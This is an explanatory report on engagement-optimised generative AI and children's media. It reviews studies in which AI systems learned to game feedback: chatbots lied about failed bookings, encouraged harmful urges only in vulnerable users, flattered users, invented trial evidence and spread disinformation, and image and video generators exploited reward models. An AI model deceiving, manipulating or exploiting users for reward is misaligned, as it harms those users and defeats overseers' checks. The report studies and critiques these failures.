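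Picking from a set of outputs also stays closer to the original model than training does. Even picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 5.9. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on earlier changes to the model, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, although reinforcement learning also had to diverge further to reach its peak.

The problem persists even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same curve for methods that learn directly from preferences. ByteDance's system uses one of these methods, DPO, as a training step.

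A generator trained once, on a fixed set of reactions, may have less of an advantage over a ranker than the earlier example suggests. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used for training and K is the permitted KL divergence. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold scores closely followed the predicted curve. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises by only about 40 percent, which is almost the same slow growth that a ranker gets from a larger pool.

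But the comparisons in that theory are chosen in advance. In a closed loop, each round brings reactions to videos that did not exist in the round before, and Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work. A generator's advantage over a ranker probably comes more from repeating the loop than from any single round of training.

Fresh feedback also helps to prevent over-optimization. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by β·d·log k. On a video platform, viewers' new reactions would correct a reward model that had begun to overestimate the watch time of strange cartoons. They would not correct the difference between watch time and what is good for the child, because the new data would still measure watch time. A platform with plenty of fresh data could therefore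 avoid the repetitive, irrelevant output that Meta saw in its ad generator and still get steadily better at maximizing watch time instead of what is good for the child.

### Videos made for one viewer

A studio that makes a cartoon for a million children has little reason to include something that will hold only one child's attention. A generator could include it at almost no extra cost. If a child can't look away from thunderstorms because they frighten her, her next cartoon could have a thunderstorm. The generator could just as easily repeat a word she finds difficult, if it were rewarded for that.

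Immorlica and colleagues show one way narrow audiences can lower quality. If there are N very different types of viewer, a creator can realistically hope to win only about 1/N of the audience, so spending much on quality isn't worthwhile. In one case they construct, the average quality that viewers get is at most 1/N under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking. With ten types, that is 0.1 against 0.67. Total engagement is sometimes also lower than if the platform had ranked by quality. These results depend on each video's own audience justifying its production cost, so the argument is much weaker if another good cartoon costs almost nothing to generate.

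Tuning a video to one child is also hard statistically, because a cartoon made for her alone yields only her reactions. ByteDance, by comparison, waited for 1,000 views before it trusted a video's click-through rate. The system would have to rely mainly on her past behaviour and that of similar children, so in practice it would often learn what works on a type of child rather than on her in particular. Even so, if every child sees something different, parents can no longer warn one another about a particular video, and a reviewer who watches a sample may miss the worst ones.

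### Feedback that changes what viewers want

The calculations so far treat viewers' tastes as fixed, but what a system shows people can change what they want. This is called an induced preference shift. It isn't always bad, and parents and teachers regularly try to cause such shifts. User tampering, in which a system increases its future reward by making its users easier to please, is more worrying.

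Suppose a child would watch gentle cartoons for 40 minutes a day. She would watch frantic ones for only 30 minutes a day for the first ten days, then get used to them and watch for 50. Over thirty days, she would watch 1,200 minutes of the gentle cartoons or 1,300 of the frantic ones. A system rewarded for each day's watch time separately would choose the gentle cartoons on the first day, while one rewarded for the month's total would do better by changing her taste. This could happen even if nobody intended it and the system had no concept of taste. The system with the daily reward could also shift her preferences, but only by accident.

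Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, simulated a loop in which a user's preferences and an image generator influence each other. In each round, the generator made 10,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, the simulated user selected 5,000, and the generator trained on those. The user's preferences then moved 1 percent of the way towards the average of the new model's pictures. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in twenty rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cat pictures came to dominate instead.

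The experiment shows how quickly a generator can lock on to an initial preference, but it is much weaker evidence about changing tastes. The simulated user wanted aeroplanes from the start, so its taste had little room to change, and the researchers had built in the rule for how preferences change. The generator still locked on when they varied how fast preferences changed.

Real images could prevent the collapse. When they made up 90 percent of each round's training data, all ten kinds remained about equally common. A mix with only a third real images, weighted towards four kinds at risk of disappearing, kept each of those four above 8 percent. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a similar loop from malicious selections, which on a video platform might come from fake accounts.

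A wider supply of content can also help. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) compares earlier models of how recommendations affect opinions. Users became polarized when only two items existed, one at each extreme, but the distribution of opinions did not change when the recommender could offer an item at any position. A generator could in principle fill the gap between the extremes, but its objective would still have to reward variety. In simulations in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), opinions moved to the extremes when the recommender gave no weight to diversity, and the gap between groups was smaller when it gave diversity some weight. Opinions on a single scale are only a rough stand-in for a child's taste in cartoons.

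### Nobody to refuse

A human maker can look at the engagement numbers and decide not to act on them. An animator might refuse to frighten small children, or keep a slow scene because it explains the story. When a generator is trained automatically on engagement, nobody makes these judgments, and any limits in the reward cover only the problems an engineer anticipated.

An automated writing system illustrates what can be lost without a human editor. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (2026) describes software that writes posts about technology, analyses their engagement, and rewrites a strategy file that it must follow next time. The top four posts in one period all opened with the reader or a tool, so the system adopted a rule that the first sentence must never be about the author. It also favoured posts with a keyword. The 18 posts with one averaged 314.1 on its engagement measure,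 and the two without one averaged 182.5. The paper describes that comparison as inconclusive, but the rule survived two rounds of analysis. Plain news announcements did badly, and the system may not try them again. A human editor might have waited for more than two posts without a keyword, or published some news anyway because readers needed it.

Human makers provide only limited protection. Suppose that in the second row of the earlier table, one maker refuses to use more than one unit of hooks. Her video has an engagement of 3 and a benefit of 1.5, but her rival's has an engagement of 6, so a platform that ranks by engagement will show the rival's. Her refusal helps the children who find her video some other way, and it would help all of them if enough makers did the same. No one seems to have counted how often makers of children's videos refuse to add hooks, or measured what happens to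 their audiences when they do.

### Simulations with simulated viewers

Recent simulations run many rounds of recommendations, reactions and retraining, which would be slow and ethically difficult to do with real children. Their results are more mixed than the simpler models suggest.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used a language model to simulate about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys and games, and ran four recommenders for 15 rounds each. In most cases, recommendations narrowed to fewer product categories. The exception was OneRec. Its recommendations stayed more evenly spread across the most detailed toy categories than in the first round, scoring 1.49 to 1.57 times the starting value. Most of its recommendations still came from a small set of items, and that concentration increased slightly. Even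 so, two shoppers' lists overlapped little on average. A system can therefore keep each person's recommendations varied while drawing mostly on a small part of its catalogue.

"Generative recommenders" such as OneRec generate the code of an item already in the catalogue, so despite their name they make no new items. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exception could be partly due to chance. They also did not check their simulated shoppers' behaviour against that of real shoppers.

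Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, varied the supply of videos on a simulated platform by having a language model plan what creators would post over three days, using current trends and each creator's recent results. Average watch time was 9.67 seconds, compared with 9.68 with a fixed template. Views became slightly less concentrated, from 0.953 to 0.942 on a scale where 1 means a single video or creator gets every view. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform's recommendations and promotion influenced viewing more than the creators' plans did.

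That result is mildly reassuring, but the simulation was unlikely to produce a different one. The plans could change a video's theme, caption and hashtags, but the videos themselves came from a library of standard types such as dance, comedy and pets. The software represented each as a short list of numbers, so no creator could discover a new way to hold a viewer's attention.

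## Do generators learn to game engagement feedback?

Language models can discover new ways to hold a viewer's attention, which the simulated creators in the last experiment could not. Several groups of researchers have trained language models on feedback to see which ways they find. A generator can exploit errors in its reward model by producing output that scores well but that no real viewer would like. It can also win a real click or a longer visit with something that misleads or harms the viewer.

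The difference matters for a children's video platform because children's new reactions can be used to correct a mistaken reward model, but if the content exploits the child, training on those reactions would produce more of it.

### Longer conversations on Chai

One of the first published tests on real users came from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more engaging. The chatbot wrote four drafts of each reply, and a reward model chose which one to send. Chai did not change the chatbot's own parameters, although it planned to train the chatbot on the same engagement signals later.

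The reward model learned from what users did after each reply. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one, and a third predicted both. Chai randomly assigned new users to one of the three versions or to the chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the changes compared with no reward model.

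| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. The difference between +12.1 and +30.3 percent is large compared with the stated uncertainty of about 4.5 points on each figure. Some replies, such as those ending on a question, may have kept people typing without making them want to return the next day. The study did not test this explanation, but its results show that two engagement signals can favour noticeably different behaviour.

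The paper's headline claim is that conversations became up to 70 percent longer. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the largest gain in the main tables is 51 percent and the text has an "X" in place of some results. The general finding is more reliable, because the company repeated the comparison many times with large groups of users.

Irvine and colleagues report only measures of engagement. They do not report how users felt afterwards, whether any conversations did harm, or how old the users were. The longer conversations may simply have been more fun. The experiment therefore shows that selecting for engagement increases engagement, but not whether the chatbot exploited anyone.

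### Rewarding a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for exploitation directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. It held short conversations with other language models, which played users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like the praised ones and fewer like the criticized ones. They repeated this cycle with new conversations until the model's ratings stopped improving.

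The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- In conversations resembling therapy, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported it. The chatbot began to encourage them.
- Users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot falsely told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
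- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot left out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it.
- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions. The chatbot agreed with them strongly, even when their opinions were extreme.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely given any except in the third situation. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

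If every user rewards a chatbot for encouraging drug use, it is not very surprising that it learns to do so. In the most important experiment, only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and appropriate advice to almost everyone else, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

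A small example shows why training can produce this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable. Ordinary users give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of sensible replies and 10 percent of harmful ones, while vulnerable users approve 30 percent of sensible replies and 90 percent of harmful ones.

| Policy | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 20 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
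| Sensible replies to everyone | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Harmful replies to vulnerable users only | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Harming all users would sharply lower the ratings, but harming only the vulnerable ones raises the total by 1.5 percent. A company that looked at the average would see a modest improvement and get no complaints from 98 percent of its users.

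Paid raters give some protection against this kind of gaming, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When the ratings come from users, the conversation can reveal which users are easy to please, and the model can learn tricks that work on them.

### Safeguards that missed it

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This helped little in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data.

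They also asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. They tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that had passed. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. This is harder to recognise as dishonest, and a user might be grateful for it.

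Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The researchers ran published tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the harmful models often did no worse than the original. When only 2 percent of users had rewarded the harmful replies, the harmful models' scores did not differ from the original's. Adding safety examples during training improved the scores, but much of the harmful behaviour remained, so a company could have wrongly concluded that its model was safe.

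The team also let one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before replying. This reasoning nearly always presented the chatbot's harmful advice as good for that user. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about intent, but it suggests that a reviewer who read the chatbot's explanations would often find them reassuring.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies in certain circumstances, and they acknowledge that the third situation was unrealistic because users who tried something harmful always had a good experience. They reasonably reply that the 2 percent result depends on only a few real users behaving this way. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings made language models better at misleading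 real people about factual and programming answers. That supports the general mechanism, though wrong answers are much less serious than encouraging drug use.

### Inventing evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real users in the two years since. The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), replaced the thumbs-up with a measure of persuasion. It used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. It had a fixed list of evidence for each case, so the researchers could check whether it had invented anything.

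The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief:

reward = final probability of conviction − initial probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

With a stubborn juror whose probability of convicting started at 10 percent, the smaller of the two main models at first raised that probability by 49 percentage points, and by 86 after 100 training steps. Over the same period, its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one case from 1804, a man was accused of killing someone he had apparently mistaken for a ghost. The evidence mentioned weeks of rumours about a phantom in Hammersmith, but one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

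Honest methods could also have worked. Across 8,800 conversations, the researchers found that logical arguments, misrepresentation and pressure all tended to go with larger changes in belief. The reward did not distinguish between these methods, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find. The models also invented more claims in two situations they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutritional advice.

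Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked a model whether an invented claim was true, later versions were more likely to accept it than earlier ones. A company therefore could not rely on such a generator to check the accuracy of its own output. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics worked best.

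One weakness is that the same language model played the juror and counted the inventions, so it might have missed the same inventions in both roles. Another is that the reward was for changing someone's mind, not for keeping them entertained.

### Posts for simulated readers

A third experiment is closer to social media. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers with different biographies, each of whom chose a favourite. The model was trained on the posts that most readers preferred. In the more successful of two training methods, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

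El and Zou tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new articles. The trained Qwen model's posts won about 57.5 percent of the comparisons. However, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts to 49, even though the models had instructions throughout to stay truthful. Some of the errors were small. One article said that at least 78 people had died in a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, and the trained model's post said 80.

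The paper's summary reports this result as a 7.5 percent gain in engagement accompanied by 188.6 percent more disinformation, but it omits the other model, Llama. Llama's posts won 52.4 percent of their comparisons while its disinformation rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Llama still produced more disinformation than the trained Qwen, so a company choosing between them would learn little from the percentage changes alone.

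El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, instead of by biographies. The results for the more successful training method varied considerably.

| Model | Description of readers | Gain over a tie | Relative change in disinformation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | Biographies | 7.5 points | +189% |
| Llama | Biographies | 2.4 points | −29% |
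| Qwen | Demographic details | 5.7 points | +77% |
| Llama | Demographic details | 5.8 points | −3% |

Llama gained slightly more than Qwen with the second audience and produced about as much disinformation as before, so a generator can become more appealing without becoming less truthful. Whether truthfulness falls seems to depend on the model, its earlier behaviour and the audience. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became more common with the first audience but slightly less common on average with the second. When people reviewed a sample, the automatic check for such encouragement was the least reliable of the checks.

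In the study's one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the result with simulated customers. This is good evidence that simulated readers can predict real preferences in sales. El and Zou did not run the same test on social media posts, and they note that real readers might recognise false claims and penalise them. The simulated readers also could only choose between two posts, not scroll past both, share one or come back the next day.

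### ChatGPT's flattering update

The clearest case with real users was an accident. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and supported doubtful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Besides flattering users, the updated model encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

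OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as those of Williams and colleagues. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt, correctly, that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

This case shows that feedback from real users can push a widely used model in a harmful direction. It is unclear how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the ratings. OpenAI also did not report the model singling out vulnerable users, which happened in the simulation. Such targeting would have been harder to notice than the flattery, which many users saw for themselves.

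### Extra people and frozen videos

Reward models for images usually learn from people's choices between two pictures, not from watch time. A generator can still exploit a reward model's mistakes, which are easier to see in pictures than in text. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a new reward model based on about 800,000 human comparisons. They also scored the pictures with an older reward model that they had not used in the training.

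Both scores rose at first. Later, the older model's score levelled off or fell, and the generator sometimes began adding people to scenes whose descriptions did not mention any. Pictures also drifted towards anime or illustration when the description did not specify a realistic style. Liu and colleagues trace the extra people to the reward model's tendency to score pictures with people higher. Penalties for moving too far from the original model delayed these problems.

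Something similar might happen with children's cartoons for a different reason. Research for *Sesame Street* found that children on screen raised attention. A generator trained on watch time might therefore add a child to every scene, even when the story didn't need one. This habit would reflect a real preference among viewers, so fresh data would not remove it.

Videos can lose motion when their generator is trained against a reward model. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an open video generator, Wan2.1, against a fixed reward model. Separate tests measured motion, image quality and how consistently the subject kept its appearance.

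| Training steps | Reward | Motion | Image quality | Consistency of subject |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The reward rose by about a sixth while motion fell by more than half. Consistency improved slightly, probably because a dog that barely moves has little chance of changing shape. Anyone who looked only at the reward and consistency would have thought training was going well. The videos also became more alike, at least in the features the reward model used. In a version without extra training on real videos, blurring began around step 15 and the videos collapsed completely by step 100.

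*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many other cases, including blank images, garish colours and gigantic captions from generators rewarded for readable text. Several causes combine to produce these failures. A reward model trained on pairs of pictures learns to predict which one people prefer, but it may rely on a shortcut, such as whether a face is present. It also gives the whole picture one score, so an attractive background can make up for a deformed hand.

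Training then leads the generator to produce outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has not learned to give the bad ones low scores. After 500 steps in the video experiment, it scored the generator's output at 0.753 and real videos at only 0.554.

The loss of variety follows partly from the mathematics. If training maximizes the reward alone, the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring video every time. With a KL penalty of strength β, like the one in Meta's ad system, the ideal trained model is

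p_trained(x) = p_original(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / (a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1)

Suppose a nearly still clip scores 0.1 more than a lively one, and β is 0.02. Training would multiply the ratio of still clips to lively ones by e⁵, or about 148. If β were 0.1, the factor would be only about 2.7. The penalty therefore slows the loss of variety but does not correct the mistaken score.

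The training method can also exaggerate small differences in scores. Group relative policy optimization, which ByteDance used for its advertisements, usually divides each score's distance from the group's average by the spread of the scores. If eight videos scored between 0.701 and 0.708, training would reinforce the best one about as strongly as if the scores had ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. A difference of 0.007 may be only noise, and Wang and colleagues list this exaggeration among the causes of reward hacking in image generators.

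### Retraining the judge

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the reward model. Su and colleagues updated theirs ten times for every change to the generator, using the generator's latest videos together with good and bad real ones. Without the bad real videos, the reward model could have learned to tell real videos from generated ones without learning which were good.

The remedy prevented the collapse. After 600 steps, the motion score had risen from the original 68.06 to 86.72, though image quality had fallen from 67.91 to 64.40. Regular updates alone were not enough. In a version that did not pull the generator's videos towards good real ones, motion rose at first but fell to 16.67 by step 450.

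On a video platform, viewers' new reactions should expose frozen clips and blank images fairly quickly, but they would not stop a generator from exploiting the viewers themselves. In the therapy experiment, the chatbot received new feedback in every round, and that feedback kept rewarding the harm.

### Training on real engagement

The advertising systems described earlier train on real clicks or purchases, so they should offer the best evidence of gaming. Meta's ad generator exploited flaws in its reward model, but predicted clicks rose for ByteDance's videos without the videos scoring worse on human standards.

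This is limited evidence that training on engagement need not make content worse. The companies did not publish any test for manipulation or look at which viewers responded. If 2 percent of viewers had clicked because an ad exploited a particular weakness, the average results could have looked the same. The ads also had limits that a free-running cartoon generator might lack, such as an advertiser's approval or a fixed list of strategies.

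The experiments that tested for manipulation used simulated people, and the systems that learned from real engagement were not tested for it. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have combined real engagement with a test for manipulation. OpenAI's update comes closest, but it was an accident, had no proper comparison group, and used ratings instead of viewing time as the signal.

### From simulated adults to children

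Some parts of the argument carry over easily to children. The mathematics of training does not depend on the viewer's age. Every experiment depended on a reward that was only a proxy for what the researchers wanted, and a child's watch time is also a proxy. A generator that can vary a story has many ways to raise watch time, just as a chatbot has many ways to earn a thumbs-up.

The visible failures in image and video models are probably less worrying for children. Preschoolers in the *Sesame Street* tests tended to look away when a lone character stood still and talked, so they probably wouldn't watch a frozen cartoon for long. A company would also notice the problem. Such failures are less likely in a system that trains only the models that plan a video, as current ad systems do.

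Targeting is harder to judge. The chatbot could read a description of each user or infer something from the conversation, while a video platform would have to rely on viewing history and perhaps a profile. Kuaishou's system already uses age in this way, so a generator could plausibly learn that certain groups of children respond strongly to frightening or frantic material. Nobody has shown that such groups exist in viewing data, or that a generator could find them among the noise. A preschooler may also share a device with a parent or sibling, which would make the child harder to identify.

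Children may be less able than adults to correct a generator by rejecting false content. El and Zou hoped that real readers would penalize fabrications, but a four-year-old who hears that whales are fish has little reason to stop watching. A teenager might know better or look it up. Teenagers can also type and leave ratings, so the chatbot experiments are more relevant to them than to preschoolers. However, none of these studies reports results for any group under 18.

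The biggest untested assumption is that children's reactions reward harmful content. Williams and colleagues built that assumption into some of their simulated users, and the chatbot learned to exploit it. Real children might watch a frightening cartoon for longer, or they might cry and hand back the tablet. They might replay a story because they enjoyed understanding it, in which case training on replays could make the stories better. El and Zou's results for two models show that the direction of the effect can differ even between similar systems with the same audience.

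A generator trained only on children's watch time would probably learn some way to raise it that does the children no good. This requires only an imperfect reward and many attempts. How harmful the result would be is much less certain, since it depends on what keeps children of different ages watching.

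## What is already happening in children's feeds?

AI-made videos are already common on the platforms that children use, but people run the feedback loop behind them. Creators make videos with generative tools, see which ones attract views, and make more of the same kind. Journalists and researchers have traced several such channels, and there is no public evidence that any of them trains a generator on children's reactions.

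### Making a song in minutes

Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes a video in which Monique Hinton, a YouTuber with more than a million followers, demonstrates the basic method of making children's videos with AI. She asked ChatGPT for "simple, repetitive" song lyrics with nonsense words such as "la la", then put them into an AI video generator. Minutes later she had an animated reel of smiling children, animals and shapes dancing among balloons and butterflies.

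In the *New York Times* article *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, Lajka also interviewed Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori school teacher who lives in Sargodha, Pakistan. Hassan works full time making animated animals and sing-along songs for her channel, Suno Kids TV, with tools she taught herself to use, such as Google's Whisk and the video generator Runway. When Lajka asked about effects that might distract children, Hassan answered that television and other children's channels rely on them too. That is partly fair, but the producers of *Sesame Street* also tested what children had learned, which view counts do not measure.

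The maker also has to get the video noticed. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by the video-editing software company Kapwing, cites a clip in which Cookie Monster teaches counting, but the numbers do not match the cookies. The clip's description contains dozens of search terms, including "toddlerlearning" and "kidsbrain", and the comments are full of meaningless strings of letters that make the video more visible.

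### Posting many videos and copying the winners

Suppose a maker posts ten cartoons, and the one with a duck gets 50,000 views while the others get about 2,000 each. The maker will probably put ducks in all of the next ten, even if the duck cartoon got its views only by luck.

This works best when videos cost almost nothing to make. In *Behind the Screen* (2026), a Brookings panel discussion, Rachel Franz of the American children's advocacy group Fairplay said that some AI channels post thousands of videos a month, while a traditional animation studio might release a few. If one video in 1,000 became a hit, a studio releasing four a month would average one hit about every 21 years. A channel posting 1,000 a month would average one hit a month, and could start copying it the same day.

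In *Slop for Kids*, Mintz and Bozzi (2025) found a similar pattern, with many videos drawing few views and a rare one drawing millions. They searched YouTube for videos from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned both AI and children, in English and Portuguese, and narrowed about 17,000 results to 522 to review by hand. They judged 228 of these to be AI-made videos for children, mostly nursery rhymes and lullabies with generated pictures. The median video in each language had only about 2,500 views, even though the researchers had discarded the least-watched videos. One Portuguese nursery rhyme, "Boi da cara preta", had 39 million.

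That video looked very different from the others on its channel, Sonia Moura Kids, and Mintz and Bozzi wonder whether the AI pictures helped it spread. The song was already popular in Brazil, so one hit isn't enough to tell.

Many of the videos in their sample closely resembled popular stories, songs or images. On the Brookings panel, Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's media, described similar borrowing. In an AI version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a surprise egg, long a favourite in children's apps and toys, rolls out of the barn. Makers also add trending topics, such as the Olympics, hoping to appear in more feeds.

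This copying is good evidence that makers respond to what is popular. It is weaker evidence that they systematically test characters or thumbnails, because no published study tracks what a channel's maker changes from one batch of videos to the next.

Teaching the method has become a business too. Mintz and Bozzi identified 676 English and 585 Portuguese videos that were probably tutorials on making AI content, particularly for children, with promises of easy money. Radesky summarized the tutorials' advice as making many videos until one trends. At a median of 2,500 views per video, most people who follow this advice probably earn very little, but tutorial makers get views whether or not their viewers earn anything.

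### Elsagate

People were mass-producing strange videos for children before generative AI. In the Elsagate scandal of 2017, thousands of videos on YouTube and its children's app, YouTube Kids, showed familiar characters such as Peppa Pig and Elsa from *Frozen* in scenes with graphic violence, sexual themes or drug use. *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the makers used tags such as "education" and "fun" to evade filters. Franz told Gioino that YouTube eventually removed 150,000 videos and several hundred channels.

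Popular characters, well-chosen tags and a recommendation system were therefore enough to bring such videos to small children. Generative tools have mainly made the videos cheaper and faster to produce. The AI videos in recent reports are more often meaningless than obscene. In one that Lajka describes, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Exceptions include a video in which animals run from a pursuer and change colour after an injection. YouTube removed it when the *Times* asked about it, but similar videos stayed on the channel.

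### How common are the videos?

The published figures range from about 2 percent to nearly 60 percent, largely because they measure different things. The table shows the main ones. The channel count comes from a 2025 study by Kapwing, which Daily Dot's *Make it stop* summarizes.

| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Kapwing, TikTok, 2026 | First 500 videos on one new account | AI slop | 59% |
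| Kapwing, YouTube Shorts, 2025 | First 500 videos on one new account | AI slop | 21% |
| Kapwing, TikTok, 2026 | 2,000 videos on pages for children's tags | AI slop | 57% |
| Lajka, YouTube Shorts, 2026 | One 15-minute session after a CoComelon video | Visuals that appeared AI-generated | Over 40% |
| Daily Dot, YouTube, 2025 | 15,000 popular channels | AI slop channels | 2% |

"AI slop" usually means careless, mass-produced AI content. But in its TikTok study, Kapwing counted as slop any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with AI-generated scripts and voices. Even a well-made cartoon would have counted if its visuals were obviously AI-generated.

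Kapwing reported that nearly 60 percent of TikTok videos served to new users and children were AI slop, but it did not use a child's account. For the children's figure, its staff looked at pages that list videos under particular tags. On the #cartoonkids page, 97 of 100 videos were AI slop, while on the #babytok page only about one in ten was. The overall figure of 57 percent depends heavily on which tags Kapwing chose. A tag page may also list videos that hardly any child sees.

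The figures for new accounts are closer to what a viewer might see, but each comes from a single account, and Kapwing ran the two tests months apart. The difference between TikTok and YouTube could therefore partly reflect chance or timing.

The *Times* test came closest to imitating how a small child watches YouTube. Over several weeks, its staff used a private browser to watch videos from channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They checked more than 1,000 videos for YouTube's AI labels and for visual errors, and also used detection software. The figure of more than 40 percent comes from one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", and the *Times* gives no average for the others. If that session included 40 videos, sampling error alone would be about 15 percentage points in either direction.

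Counting channels rather than videos can also understate how much of a feed is AI slop, because a small number of channels that post constantly can take up a large part of it. Only 278 of the 15,000 popular channels were AI slop, but together they had 63 billion views.

Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026) repeats the 40 percent and 21 percent figures and adds no new measurements. It presents them as general findings about recommendations after popular preschool shows and about all new users' Shorts, although they come from a single session and a single account. Fairplay also puts the annual revenue of the top AI slop channels "targeting kids" at over $4.25 million. That figure probably comes from Kapwing's 2025 study too. PPC Land's *One third of YouTube Shorts feed now consists of AI generated slop* reports $4 million to $4.25 million as the estimated annual revenue of top AI slop channels in general.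 Kapwing took its estimates from Social Blade, a website that uses public viewing figures and has no access to YouTube's payment data. BetaNews' *Study finds AI slop videos spreading fast across YouTube* reports an estimate of over $4 million for the study's most-watched channel alone, India's Bandar Apna Dost.

A better measurement would start from what real children watched. Radesky's lab asks parents of toddlers to copy the links from their children's YouTube histories. It has begun to find AI-made videos among them, though she did not say what share of the videos they make up. In a study she had not yet published, average video quality was lowest for Black families, slightly higher for Hispanic families and highest for white families. She attributes this largely to what the algorithm shows families, not to parents' choices. Her team has not yet examined whether AI-made videos follow the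 same pattern.

### What attracts views

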